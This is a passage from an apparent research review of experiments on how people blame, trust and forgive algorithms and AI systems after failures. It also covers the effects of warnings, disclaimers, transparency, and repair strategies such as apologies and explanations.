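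Participants became only slightly more forgiving of algorithms, though. In the admissions study, the gap narrowed mostly because people became harsher towards the human. Ratings of the human's mistake rose from 4.23 to 4.60, while ratings of the algorithm's mistake fell from 5.01 to 4.91.

The description had a much larger effect on what participants wanted to use in future. The table shows how many of them recommended the human or the algorithm after it failed the test.

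| Usual choice | Task | Still recommended the human | Still recommended the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Admissions | 55% | 11% |
| Human | Loudspeakers | 48% | 6% |
| Algorithm | Admissions | 18% | 19% |
| Algorithm | Loudspeakers | 7% | 31% |

Participants judged the algorithm's mistakes slightly less severely when told it was the usual choice, one that most colleges had relied on for ten years. That description probably raised their expectations, because a method with such a long record sounds dependable. The result therefore fits poorly with the idea that high expectations make reactions to failure worse.

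Tariq and colleagues didn't measure expectations, so this argument rests on a guess about what participants thought. Participants had read that developing an algorithm or training an officer takes a lot of time and money, so they may have recommended keeping a flawed but established method because it was cheaper. They might also have assumed that most colleges use whatever works best, and that the alternative must be even worse. The studies asked about severity and future use but not about blame.

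### Raising expectations on purpose

Only a few experimenters have directly changed what people expect of machines. Renier and colleagues gave participants a story about John, who was short of money and applied for a job or a mortgage. Either a person or an algorithm wrongly rejected him, and he had to cut back on food or lost his home. Some participants who read about an algorithm also read that such algorithms make fewer mistakes than humans, while others read that they make just as many.

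In the 406 usable responses, participants found the mistake about equally acceptable and felt about equally bad about it, whether or not the algorithm was supposed to be the better one. If high expectations made people harsher, the supposedly better algorithm should have provoked a stronger reaction. Renier and colleagues suggest that one error was enough to make the algorithm seem "broken", so that its usual performance no longer mattered, which is how the first nurse would react.

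The test was weak, however. The information about performance was a single sentence, and the researchers excluded 258 people, nearly four in ten of those who read about an algorithm, for failing questions about it. They also didn't check whether the sentence had changed anyone's expectations. An algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than a loan officer could still make many, so even participants who believed the sentence may not have expected the algorithm to be nearly perfect.

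Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, found that high expectations made people react worse to an AI's unfavorable decision. Their 599 American participants imagined applying for a dream job or suing someone. In the scenario, experts gave them either a 97% or a 50% chance of success, and then a human or an AI decided against them. With a 50% chance, participants thought the human's and the AI's decisions were about equally fair. With a 97% chance, they thought the AI's decision was clearly less fair, while their opinion of the human's decision hardly changed.

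This is the closest thing to direct evidence that disappointed expectations make people harsher towards machines in particular. But the difference between reactions to humans and AI accounted for less than 2% of the variation in fairness ratings. Also, the 97% was the applicant's chance of getting the job, not the AI's accuracy. An outstanding applicant who is rejected has good reason to think somebody made a mistake, while an applicant with even odds doesn't. Participants may have assumed that a human interviewer had noticed something about them in person, but that an AI had got it wrong.

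In an earlier experiment with 541 people, Jones-Jang and Park used stories about a fatal brain operation and a lost lawsuit. Participants rated the AI 0.44 points less fair than the human on a five-point scale. The belief that the AI had performed inconsistently accounted for only 0.10 points of that gap. The researchers treated this belief as a sign of disappointed expectations, but they measured it after a single failure and never asked what participants had expected.

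High expectations can also increase reliance on a machine that makes mistakes. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) describes experiments by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in which people took more advice from a decision aid when the researchers said it was more accurate and when it performed more accurately. So a strong claim about accuracy doesn't always backfire when a machine makes mistakes.

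### Blame can move the other way

The story about John also shows that a harsher reaction does not always mean more blame. Among 709 participants, those who read about an algorithm found the mistake less acceptable and felt slightly worse about it than those who read about a human. But they blamed the algorithm less, giving it an average of 3.4 out of 5, while the other group gave the human 3.8.

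Whether a human or an algorithm had failed accounted for about 6% of the variation in blame, but only 2% in acceptance and 1% in negative feelings. It mattered most for what participants wanted to happen next, where it accounted for 12%. They were much keener to stop using the algorithm (3.4) than to fire the human (2.4). That comparison isn't quite fair, because firing people takes away their income. People can also want to stop using a faulty tool without blaming it.

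Participants also forgave the algorithm less than the human, even though they blamed it less. This makes sense if forgiving means letting go of a grievance against someone who could have done better. Many people may think a machine isn't a suitable target for blame or forgiveness.

Renier and colleagues also directly tested whether expectations affect blame, which few studies have done. Some participants read that such algorithms outperform humans, some read that they perform equally well, and the rest read nothing about performance. Blame for the algorithm didn't differ reliably between the three groups. The weaknesses of that single sentence about performance apply here too, so the result is not strong evidence that expectations make no difference.

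Other researchers have found that people blame machines more than humans, but haven't tested whether expectations are the reason. In *Why Is Artificial Intelligence Blamed More?*, Hong, Wang and Lanz (2020) had 284 people read about a car accident and judge how responsible the driver was. Participants blamed an AI driver more than a human one, and blamed both more when the victim died. The researchers think people blame an AI more because it seems unlike them. Participants might also have expected the AI to drive better, or have distrusted it from the start, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

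The same problem affects *The Blame Game*, the study by Zhang and colleagues in which drivers were supposed to guess that a stopped bus meant pedestrians. In incidents ranging from near misses to major accidents, its 206 participants usually blamed the automated system more than a human who had done the same thing. They applied a double standard, but they may not have expected the machine to perform better, since Franklin and colleagues suggested that people can demand more of a machine than they expect it to deliver.

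The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) reports that consumers were more forgiving of failed marketing algorithms than of humans who failed. The underlying paper, *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), predicted this based on mind perception. These consumers were reacting to a brand, so their answers don't show how much they blamed the algorithm itself.

The best hint that high expectations raise blame comes from the small air traffic control experiment by Gall and Stanton, in which participants blamed junior human-like teammates less than equally accurate senior ones. But participants may have thought that senior teammates had different duties, as well as expecting them to perform better.

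What people expect of a driver is hard to separate from what the driver can do. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed both human and automated drivers more for mistakes in simple situations, where success is easiest to expect. Success is also easiest to achieve there, so participants may have blamed the drivers because the crash was avoidable, not because it was surprising. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to tell participants that a car can avoid a crash but rarely does.

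All these experimenters told participants who or what had made the mistake. When the source of a mistake is in dispute, high expectations can protect a machine from blame, as they did for Horizon.

Low expectations of a machine don't necessarily protect the people who use it from blame, either. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) discussed situations in which an AI had behaved badly, and in every one, some of them criticised the user, usually for not understanding what the AI could and couldn't do. One wondered why a user had kept arguing with an AI instead of walking away, and another said they would have switched to a different model. If the family of the woman with the heart attack learned that everyone in the emergency department knew the software was unreliable, they might blame the software less and the nurse more.

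## Does telling people about a system's limits beforehand help?

A hospital could tell its nurses, before they use triage software, that the software sometimes misses heart attacks in patients without chest pain. The nurses would then expect less of it, and a failure of this kind wouldn't shock them. They might also know which patients to check. A warning can bring one of these benefits without the other.

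Researchers call this kind of disclosure transparency, which covers information about how a system works, how reliable it is and where it fails. The experiments below mostly measured trust and reliance, and provide little evidence about blame.

### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it when it gets too close to the car in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports an experiment in which 51 people used such a system in a driving simulator after reading one of three descriptions of it. One group of 17 read a correct description. Another read an idealised one that left out the problems. The third read an over-cautious one that added problems that never occurred.

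Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway three times over six weeks, with the same cruise control. Trust rose steadily among drivers who had read the correct description and those who had read the over-cautious one, though it started lower in the second group. Among drivers who had read the idealised description, trust fell steadily and did not recover.

This is one of the few experiments in which people had different expectations of the same machine and then saw it fail in the same ways. It supports the idea that inflated expectations make the loss of trust worse. But low expectations in general don't seem to protect trust, because the over-cautious group expected the least and had no lasting advantage over the correctly informed group. Drivers kept their trust if they knew about the particular problems they would meet.

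Beggiato also had participants work on a separate visual task while driving, and used their pace as a sign of how closely they were watching the road. A driver who expects trouble should look up more and get less of the task done. The correctly informed drivers worked more slowly on the task when the cruise control was likely to need help. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had met the problem once.

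These results are better evidence than the trust scores that advance information helps, because paying attention at the right moments is useful however much drivers trust the system. Trust kept rising in the correctly informed group, although the cruise control was no better on the third drive than on the first. We can't tell whether those drivers had been too wary at the start or were becoming complacent.

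The over-cautious warnings soon lost their effect. By the second drive, participants had begun to forget the problems that hadn't occurred, and they paid less attention in situations where they had expected those problems. This was harmless because the problems were invented, but people can also forget real limits. In a second study, 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove a real car with cruise control ten times over two months. Their trust grew quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving. They too tended to forget the limits they hadn't encountered.

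This is worrying because some of the most dangerous failures are rare. A driver could go for years without encountering a failure that takes up half a page of the manual. Beggiato recommends reminding drivers of such limits from time to time, perhaps on the car's display. The reminders would have to be infrequent enough that people still read them.

### When drivers expect a malfunction

Researchers in Germany tested the effect of advance information with a more capable car, which drove itself along a simulated motorway and overtook other vehicles. About half of the 47 participants learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the sensors, and that the car would then pull over and stop. This group also experienced such a stop during practice. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

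During the main drive, the car malfunctioned for some people in each group. Among those who hadn't received the information, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 out of 7, then recovered to 5.55 soon afterwards without an apology or explanation. Among the informed drivers, trust went from 5.75 to 5.67, a change that could be due to chance. The information also hadn't detectably lowered trust before the drive.

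These results don't show how much the information helped. The informed drivers had already experienced a harmless malfunction, which may have reassured them more than the information did. Each group that experienced the malfunction also had only 11 or 12 people, so the difference between the two groups is uncertain. The car always stopped safely, too, and knowing about reflections would probably have been less reassuring if it had hit the truck.

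Preventing a drop in trust that would reverse within minutes is a modest benefit. It would matter more outside the laboratory, where people who lose trust in a system can switch it off before that trust has time to recover.

### Knowing why a machine makes mistakes

Explaining why a machine might err can also preserve unwarranted trust in it. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) used the camouflaged-soldier task again in three studies with students. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they were told why the aid might err. That explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the trust was unwarranted.

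That is slightly surprising in light of Weiner's theory. Suppose students are told that the aid mistakes shadows for people. This is a stable cause, so they should expect more mistakes and trust the aid less. But perhaps the explanation also makes the problem seem smaller, because students who might otherwise think the aid is broken may decide that it only has trouble with shadows.

Whether they are right depends on how many mistakes the shadows cause. Imagine two hospitals with different triage tools, one wrong about 5% of patients and the other about 40%. Both tools miss heart attacks without chest pain, so nurses at both can truthfully be told the same reason their tool makes mistakes. If hearing this makes the nurses rely more on the tools, it could help patients at the first hospital and harm patients at the second.

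The nurses therefore need to know how often the tool fails and with which patients. Suppose 20 of the tool's 50 mistakes per 1,000 patients involve a group of 40 who have nausea or back pain but no chest pain. A nurse who knows this can examine those 40 herself and catch up to 20 mistakes. If she knew only that the tool is wrong 5% of the time and examined 40 patients at random, she could expect to find two.

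### Seeing the data behind a forecast

The makers of a system can show people the data it uses and let them look for mistakes, instead of describing its weaknesses. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) tested this in two experiments and analysed the answers of 363 students in total. The students decided whether a school should close for snow, which it had to do if at least six inches fell. Each student saw 20 automated forecasts. Ten came with raw data, shown as symbols for temperature, humidity and air pressure and a map of the storm and the wind direction. The forecasts pointed to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% for others, but nobody told the students which.

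The two experiments differed in what caused the mistakes. In the first, the weather was unpredictable, so the forecast could be wrong even though it always matched the raw data. In the second, the data matched the snow that actually fell, so a student who understood the symbols could see when the system had miscalculated.

The table shows what changed when students saw the raw data.

| Measure | Experiment 1: data agree with the forecast | Experiment 2: data agree with the actual snowfall |
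|---|---|---|
| Trust in each forecast | Higher | Higher |
| Trust in the forecaster at the end | No reliable change | Higher, mainly at 70% reliability |
| Following the forecast | No reliable change | Less often, mainly at 70% reliability |
| Correct decisions | Fewer | No reliable change |

In the first experiment, the data couldn't expose any mistakes, but they still raised trust in each forecast by roughly half a point on a six-point scale. In the second, students overruled the forecasts more often when they saw the data, as Short had expected. But their decisions were no more accurate, so the extra overrides must have hurt about as often as they helped.

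The symbols may partly explain the poor result, and better ones might have improved it. Students had to work out for themselves how to combine the symbols, and several found them confusing. The forecasts with raw data also predicted different amounts of snow from those without, which may have made some of the decisions harder. Most of the direct comparisons between the two experiments were not statistically significant, so the differences between the columns are only suggestive. Short also cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023), in which transparency raised trust and reliance on average and substantially reduced errors.

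The students liked the raw data anyway. About four in five preferred the forecasts that came with it, and more than half wrongly thought those forecasts were more accurate. A company that asked its customers whether they found such information helpful would get encouraging but misleading answers.

### How often should people follow an imperfect system?

Students given forecasts that were 70% reliable followed them more than 80% of the time. Short thinks people should rely on a system in proportion to its reliability, and so considers this too often. But following that standard can lead to worse decisions.

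Overruling a system that is usually right only helps if one has some way of telling when it is wrong. Suppose a student has no idea which forecasts are wrong. If she follows all of them, she will be right 70% of the time. If she follows a random 70% and does the opposite for the rest, she will be right about 58% of the time, with 49% coming from following correct forecasts (70% of 70%) and 9% from overruling wrong ones (30% of 30%).

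Short suggests telling people how reliable a system is so that they don't have to find out by trial and error. The experiments didn't test this, but it could have helped some students. Those who got 90% reliable forecasts thought 16% to 18% of the forecasts had been wrong, when 10% had been.

### Detailed warnings about chatbots

Chatbot companies often rely on a much shorter warning, such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared this disclaimer with more detailed information about the risks of using chatbots for health advice. Their 500 American participants all looked at the same five prepared conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness. For 116 of them, the only warning was the generic disclaimer at the bottom of the chat window.

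The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card described a risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. In one example, someone asked how to prepare for starting a family with a partner, and the chatbot assumed the partner was a husband. Some participants read about risks specific to health, and others about risks of chatbots in general. Some also read about the causes, such as chatbots generating text from probabilities.

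Participants who had read the cards trusted chatbots less than those who had seen only the disclaimer (2.73 versus 3.13 out of 5, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations). The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining the causes made no reliable further difference.

The cards didn't make people more confident about when to use a chatbot for health questions. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. In written comments, participants often said they would be careful and verify important information, but rarely explained what they would verify or how.

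Zhou and colleagues had hoped to raise this confidence. That was an odd goal, because among participants who saw only the generic disclaimer, those who knew least about chatbots trusted them most and were already the most confident about when to use them. Among those who read the cards, the gaps in trust and confidence between less and more knowledgeable participants were smaller, and only the more knowledgeable were more confident than similarly knowledgeable participants who saw only the disclaimer.

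That looks like an improvement, but the researchers measured knowledge with only two quiz questions and never checked whether people made good decisions. They also had no measure of how accurate chatbots are on health, so we can't tell whether a trust score of 3.13 was too high or 2.73 too low. And people who have just read a series of cards about bad answers may report less trust partly because they can guess what the researchers are looking for.

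The effect also depended on what people wanted from a chatbot. The cards made participants less inclined to choose a chatbot over a web search for medical questions or advice on living with an impairment. Participants preferred a chatbot for companionship whether or not they had read the cards, perhaps because people who want company don't care much that chatbots get drug doses wrong.

Every group saw a disclaimer, so the experiment can't show whether the words "AI can make mistakes" have any effect. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small survey, 52 people rated short texts about finance, health and AI with a disclaimer at the top, one at the end in small or bold type, or none. The disclaimer's position made no reliable difference to how much people thought it had influenced them. But they rated this influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so the question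 clearly didn't work as intended.

Some of Todkar's participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one was more confident in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limits. This is plausible, since people often trust an expert more for admitting uncertainty, but we can't tell from a few comments how common the reaction is.

### When lower trust makes decisions worse

People can trust a system less without getting better at judging its answers. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The user decides correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

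At first, the user accepts 76 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. This gives 78 correct decisions, because the user also rejects two wrong answers. Then the user reads a warning that chatbots make mistakes, becomes more suspicious, and accepts only 60 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Correct decisions fall to 65, made up of 60 right answers accepted and five wrong ones rejected. The last row of the table shows the results with a warning that helps the user recognise some of the wrong answers.

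| Situation | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 76 | 18 | 78 |
| General warning | 60 | 15 | 65 |
| Warning that helps to spot errors | 76 | 8 | 88 |

After the general warning, the user accepts three-quarters of both the right and the wrong answers. Rejecting every fourth answer without reading it would work just as well. By one common measure the user has still improved, because their overall acceptance rate has fallen from 94% to 75%, which is closer to the chatbot's 80% accuracy.

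The general warning might still be worthwhile if wrong answers are dangerous enough. It stops the user from accepting three wrong answers but also 16 right ones, so it does more good than harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than about five times as bad as rejecting a right one. That is unlikely for a soup recipe but could easily be true of a drug dose, especially if a user who doubts the answer only has to spend a few minutes calling a pharmacist.

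*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports the same trade-off among people who used a chatbot to answer questions. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. The study did not randomly assign levels of trust, so other differences between people may have contributed. But if trust itself causes this trade-off, a warning that only lowers trust will help people when the chatbot is wrong and hurt them when it is right.

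### What a disclaimer did to real choices

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, counted both kinds of mistake. They asked 400 Americans to answer two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw a chatbot's advice, and then answered again, earning a bonus for good answers. The researchers chose the advice so that much of it was wrong.

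One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words the chatbot had been least certain about. The last group got an explanation that only implied the answer, so they had to work it out.

The first two columns of figures below show how often participants switched to the chatbot's answer on the logic questions after initially disagreeing with it. The other columns show how many decisions in 100 such disagreements would be correct at those rates, with a poor adviser and with a better one. Keeping one's own answer counts as correct whenever the advice is wrong.

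| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions if 50% of advice is right | Correct decisions if 80% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% | 55 | 62 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 64 | 68 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 57 | 54 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 61 | 59 |

Highlighting and implied answers both made people more suspicious of wrong advice, but seemingly of right advice too. Both methods would help a little if half the advice were wrong, and do slight harm if 80% were right. This assumes people would treat a better adviser the same way, which they might not if they noticed how good it was. Even so, a warning tested on a bad system may not suit a good one.

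The simple disclaimer worked best. Participants who saw it followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, so it seems to have improved their judgment as well as making them more cautious. They also gained less confidence after following wrong advice than after following right advice, which suggests they had some sense of when the advice might be wrong.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Neither change in behaviour was statistically reliable on its own, and the two combined only just were. Bo and colleagues made many comparisons, so that result could be due to chance. On the jar questions, the disclaimer made people move less towards the chatbot's estimate in general, but it didn't detectably improve their ability to tell good advice from bad.

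It is also unclear why the disclaimer would have helped with logic. The researchers deliberately chose questions that are hard to look up, so participants could "verify" the advice only by thinking again. Thinking again may have been enough to help. But each person saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a message that appears under every answer.

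The disclaimer changed how people used the advice but did not reliably lower their ratings of its accuracy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites this experiment as the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, although the disclaimer results look more like the reverse.

### Does a warning move blame to the user?

A warning might also change who is blamed when something goes wrong, which gives companies another reason to include one. None of these experiments tested this directly. To do so, researchers would have to describe the same harm to different groups, with and without a warning, and ask how much blame each party deserves.

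Todkar asked participants about responsibility for harm, but only after they had seen texts both with and without disclaimers, so their answers can't show what effect the disclaimers had. In Zhou and colleagues' study, some participants blamed users, for instance for "user error by oversharing" private information. Others thought the chatbot should tell people to see a doctor, and one pointed out that "no one has yet decided who is liable if the AI is wrong". These comments came only from people who had read the cards, so there is nothing to compare them with.

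Under the path model of blame, a warning could increase blame for both the user and the company. A user who has read the warning could more easily have foreseen the harm, and so could a company that described the failure in its own manual.

The blame a user deserves should depend on how useful the warning was. If the hospital tells the triage nurse that the software misses heart attacks without chest pain, she knows which patients to examine, and it is fair to expect her to examine them if she has time. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help her choose. She can't re-examine everyone, and if she could, the hospital would have little use for the software. If people blame her more because she saw this vague warning, the warning has helped make her a moral crumple zone.

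Real cases don't settle the question. The Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible despite its warnings, but the jurors had much else to consider, so we can't isolate the effect of the warnings.

Information about a machine can also move blame away from people, as the robot's explanations did in Kim and Hinds's experiment. But those explanations came while people were working with the robot, and a disclaimer read in advance could easily have the opposite effect.

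With chatbots, the user is often also the victim. Suppose someone takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice and suffers an injury worth $100,000. If the disclaimer leads a jury to raise that person's share of the fault from 10% to 30%, and the court reduces compensation by that share, the person receives $20,000 less. That would be particularly unfair if the disclaimer hadn't helped the person recognise that the dose was wrong.

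## What can restore trust after a failure?

After a hospital's triage software has missed a heart attack, it is too late for a warning, but the hospital can keep using the software and hope that months of good recommendations restore the nurses' trust. The software company can account for the failure, for example by apologizing or explaining what went wrong. It can also correct the fault and show the nurses that it has done so.

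Researchers usually call a remedy successful if trust goes back up. That suits the company, but it helps patients only if the software deserves the trust. A nurse who goes back to trusting software that still misses heart attacks will miss them too. The experiments on machines described below measured trust, reliance or people's choices, and none measured whether a remedy changed whom people blamed.

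### Improving after a bad start

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested whether trust rises when a machine gets better. Participants played geologists who saw an image of blue and orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49, for 1.2 seconds and decided which color was more common. An automated aid recommended an answer each time. In the first experiment, with 98 people, one group's aid started at 50% accuracy and improved by ten percentage points after every 50 images until it was perfect. The other group's aid started perfect and declined to 50%.

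Trust fell in the second group after a delay. But it also fell steadily in the first group, even though the aid kept improving. In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid that was right 70% of the time at first and perfect by the fourth set of 50 images. Their trust rose until the fourth set, then levelled off.

Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust has difficulty recovering once people have used a very unreliable system, and suggest that a system should be about 70% reliable before anyone uses it. But the task had only two possible answers, so an aid that was right half the time was no better than guessing, and people had good reason to dismiss it at first. Participants never learned which answers were correct, so they had little chance to notice when the aid improved. The people who started with a 70% reliable aid also trusted it less during the first 50 images than those who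 started at 50%. If the worse start had damaged trust, one would expect the opposite. Nor can 70% be a general rule, because triage software with that reliability would misjudge 300 of every 1,000 patients.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the first experiment with 80 people and told them the correct answer after every image. Trust still didn't rise or fall with the aid's reliability. People who had started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even at the end, when it was no more accurate than chance. Their first impression seems to have persisted despite the feedback.

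In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had 80 people answer before seeing an automated aid's recommendation, then let them change their answers. Trust ratings hardly moved. But participants whose aid was improving tended to switch to its answer more often over time, while those whose aid was getting worse tended to switch less often. Neither trend was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was. If the result holds up, good performance can restore appropriate reliance even when people don't report more trust.

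Trust recovers more easily after a single failure in an otherwise good record. In *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019), trust in a simulated car recovered soon after its one malfunction, without an apology.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Much of the research on what to say after a machine fails comes from Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, who study robots at the University of Michigan. Esterwood and Robert (2022) define trust repair as an effort to restore trust after a real or perceived violation. They list its usual forms as apologies, denials, explanations and promises.

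The results for apologies are mixed. In *Having The Right Attitude* (2022), the same researchers counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it didn't. They later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared some form of repair with none. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, 2025).

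According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects after repeated mistakes, while denials were consistently the least effective. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that a denial can be worse than no repair. It also describes promises as risky, because trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it makes another mistake after a simpler form of repair.

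Denials can repair trust between people, however. In two experiments with 465 participants, *Denials and apologies* found that denials worked better than apologies after violations of integrity, such as dishonesty. The experiments examined whether these responses work by changing how responsible the wrongdoer seems. An apology for lying confirms the lie, while a denial leaves some doubt. When someone has just watched a robot drop a box, a denial can't create much doubt, which may be why denials do so badly for robots.

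Anything a machine says to repair trust works less well after repeated mistakes. Safety+Health's *'Three strikes'* describes an experiment in which a robot made three mistakes while working with people and tried to repair trust after each one. None of the four repair strategies fully restored it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that trust may not have enough time to recover between repeated violations. Participants also had a good reason to stop listening, because a third apology for the same kind of mistake suggests that the robot didn't change after the first two.

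*When Robots Say No* also describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions. In different versions, the robot attributed this to its lack of integrity, its lack of ability or an outside cause, or gave no explanation. Pointing to an outside cause repaired trust best. This is a problem for anyone who wants trust to be warranted, because a company that chose whichever explanation best repaired trust would always choose one that clears its own product.

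A truthful explanation may help patients more even if it restores less trust. Suppose the software company tells the nurses that its tool misses heart attacks in patients without chest pain, and that it has no solution yet. The nurses should then trust the tool less with those patients and about as much as before with everyone else. A researcher who measured only whether overall trust had recovered would call this explanation a failure. An explanation can also raise trust too much. Dzindolet's students trusted an aid more after getting an explanation, even when the aid didn't deserve it.

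In an experiment with 162 participants, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) found that people generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error to routine or purely sympathetic ones, though they sometimes preferred the sympathetic apology when the error involved bias. Preferring an apology does not necessarily mean trusting the chatbot that gives it.

### An explanation for a bad investment

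Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, tested explanations from financial advisers. Their 294 South Korean participants imagined receiving advice in three rounds, from either a human expert or an AI. For about two-thirds of them, the fund recommended in the second round lost money. Half of these people then read an explanation that mentioned a decline in biotech, global interest rates and the risk of concentrating investments.

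Trust in the human and the AI dropped after the loss, with no detectable difference between the two. By the third round, trust had risen above its starting point, whether or not people had read the explanation.

| Group | Trust in round 1 (out of 7) | Trust in round 3 (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Loss, then explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Loss, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

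Han and Ko conclude that explanations helped trust recover, because the ratings of the last two groups changed in reliably different ways over the three rounds. But these groups began and ended almost level, so the difference must come mainly from the second round. According to the paper, participants gave their second-round ratings before they read the explanation. So either the groups already differed before the explanation, or participants gave the ratings later than the paper describes. In both cases, the people who received no explanation ended up trusting their adviser about as much as those who received one.

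Trust also rose among people who had never seen a loss, so part of the recovery may come from spending longer with the adviser. It is also hard to judge how much trust the adviser deserved. Luck affects whether an investment makes money, so one bad result is weak evidence about the quality of the advice. The participants were making imaginary decisions, and might have been slower to forgive an adviser who had lost their real savings.

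### A robot that takes the blame

A robot that explains a failure can also say whose fault it was. In *I think you are doing a bad job!*, van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021) had 60 students each play a counting game with Pepper, a humanoid robot. A hidden experimenter controlled what Pepper said. The screen always showed the team in sixth place, and Pepper then blamed either itself ("I think I am doing a bad job") or the student ("I think you are doing a bad job"). The individual scores on the screen either supported or contradicted this remark.

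Students who heard the robot Pepper blame itself found it friendlier and more trustworthy than students it blamed, and were more willing to work with it again. But their ratings of how dependably it performed weren't reliably higher. In a second game, Pepper disagreed with most of the students' answers, and those who had heard it blame itself gave in somewhat more often, though that difference could be due to chance.

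Whether the remark was true made no detectable difference to any measure of trust. A robot that took the blame for its partner's poor score seemed about as trustworthy as one that admitted its own. This trust has little justification, because a programmer can make any robot say that it is doing a bad job. However, the students seem to have judged the robot's manners separately from its counting.

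Pepper never stayed silent about the result, so the experiment can't show whether blaming itself raised trust or blaming the student lowered it. The second is plausible, since almost all the students Pepper blamed reacted indignantly. Van der Hoorn and colleagues also didn't measure how much the students blamed the robot or themselves. When a machine takes the blame, people might be kinder to it, or they might be persuaded that it really was at fault.

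### Why people may forgive "AI" sooner than "an algorithm"

In Weiner's terms, people should regain trust more easily when they think a failure had an unstable cause, one that won't last. A system's description can encourage this belief before a failure. Candrian and Scherer told some participants that their forecasting system was "AI", which learns, and others that it was "algorithmic", which follows fixed rules. After the system made one large error in the first experiment (286 people), the algorithmic group thought a similar error was more likely to happen again than the AI group did, by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale.

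Both groups then saw the same nearly perfect forecasts for six more rounds. Trust grew again in both, but more slowly in the algorithmic group. The second experiment, with 657 people, used forecasts of stock prices or of cryptocurrency prices, which are harder to predict. The third, with 561 people, used only stock prices, and half of the participants received a short explanation of the error. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how many points of trust people regained per round, on a scale from 0 to 100.

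| Experiment | Task | "AI" | "Algorithmic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students' grades | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Stock prices | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Cryptocurrency prices | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Stock prices, no explanation | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Stock prices, explanation | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The explanation made no difference to trust immediately after the error. In the following rounds, it helped trust in the algorithmic system recover nearly twice as fast but had no detectable effect on recovery for the AI. Candrian and Scherer think the explanation made the algorithmic system's error seem less permanent, while people already saw the AI's error that way. That fits the theory, but they didn't measure in this experiment whether the explanation changed what people thought about the cause.

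The researchers also argue that a harder task removes the disadvantage of the label "algorithmic", because people blame the error partly on the task. In the cryptocurrency task, the two labels made no reliable difference to trust. But the labels' effect on trust after the error didn't differ by a statistically reliable amount between the two tasks either, so the harder task may have changed nothing.

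Participants read a description of the system along with its label, so the word "AI" may matter less than the claim that the system learns. If that claim is true, the faster recovery is reasonable, because a system that learns might avoid a mistake that fixed rules would repeat under the same conditions. But a company could get the same benefit by calling a rule-based product "AI", a practice known as AI washing. Candrian and Scherer warn against this and recommend explaining the error instead. Even a true label can mislead, because a system that learned from data before it went on sale won't necessarily learn from a mistake the customer has just seen.

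### Showing that the mistake has been corrected

A system's makers can let people see it correct a mistake instead of describing it as able to learn. This could help machines in particular, since participants in Dietvorst's experiments thought humans were better at learning from mistakes. Sun and Cryder, in *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic*, compared corrections by algorithms and humans in three experiments.

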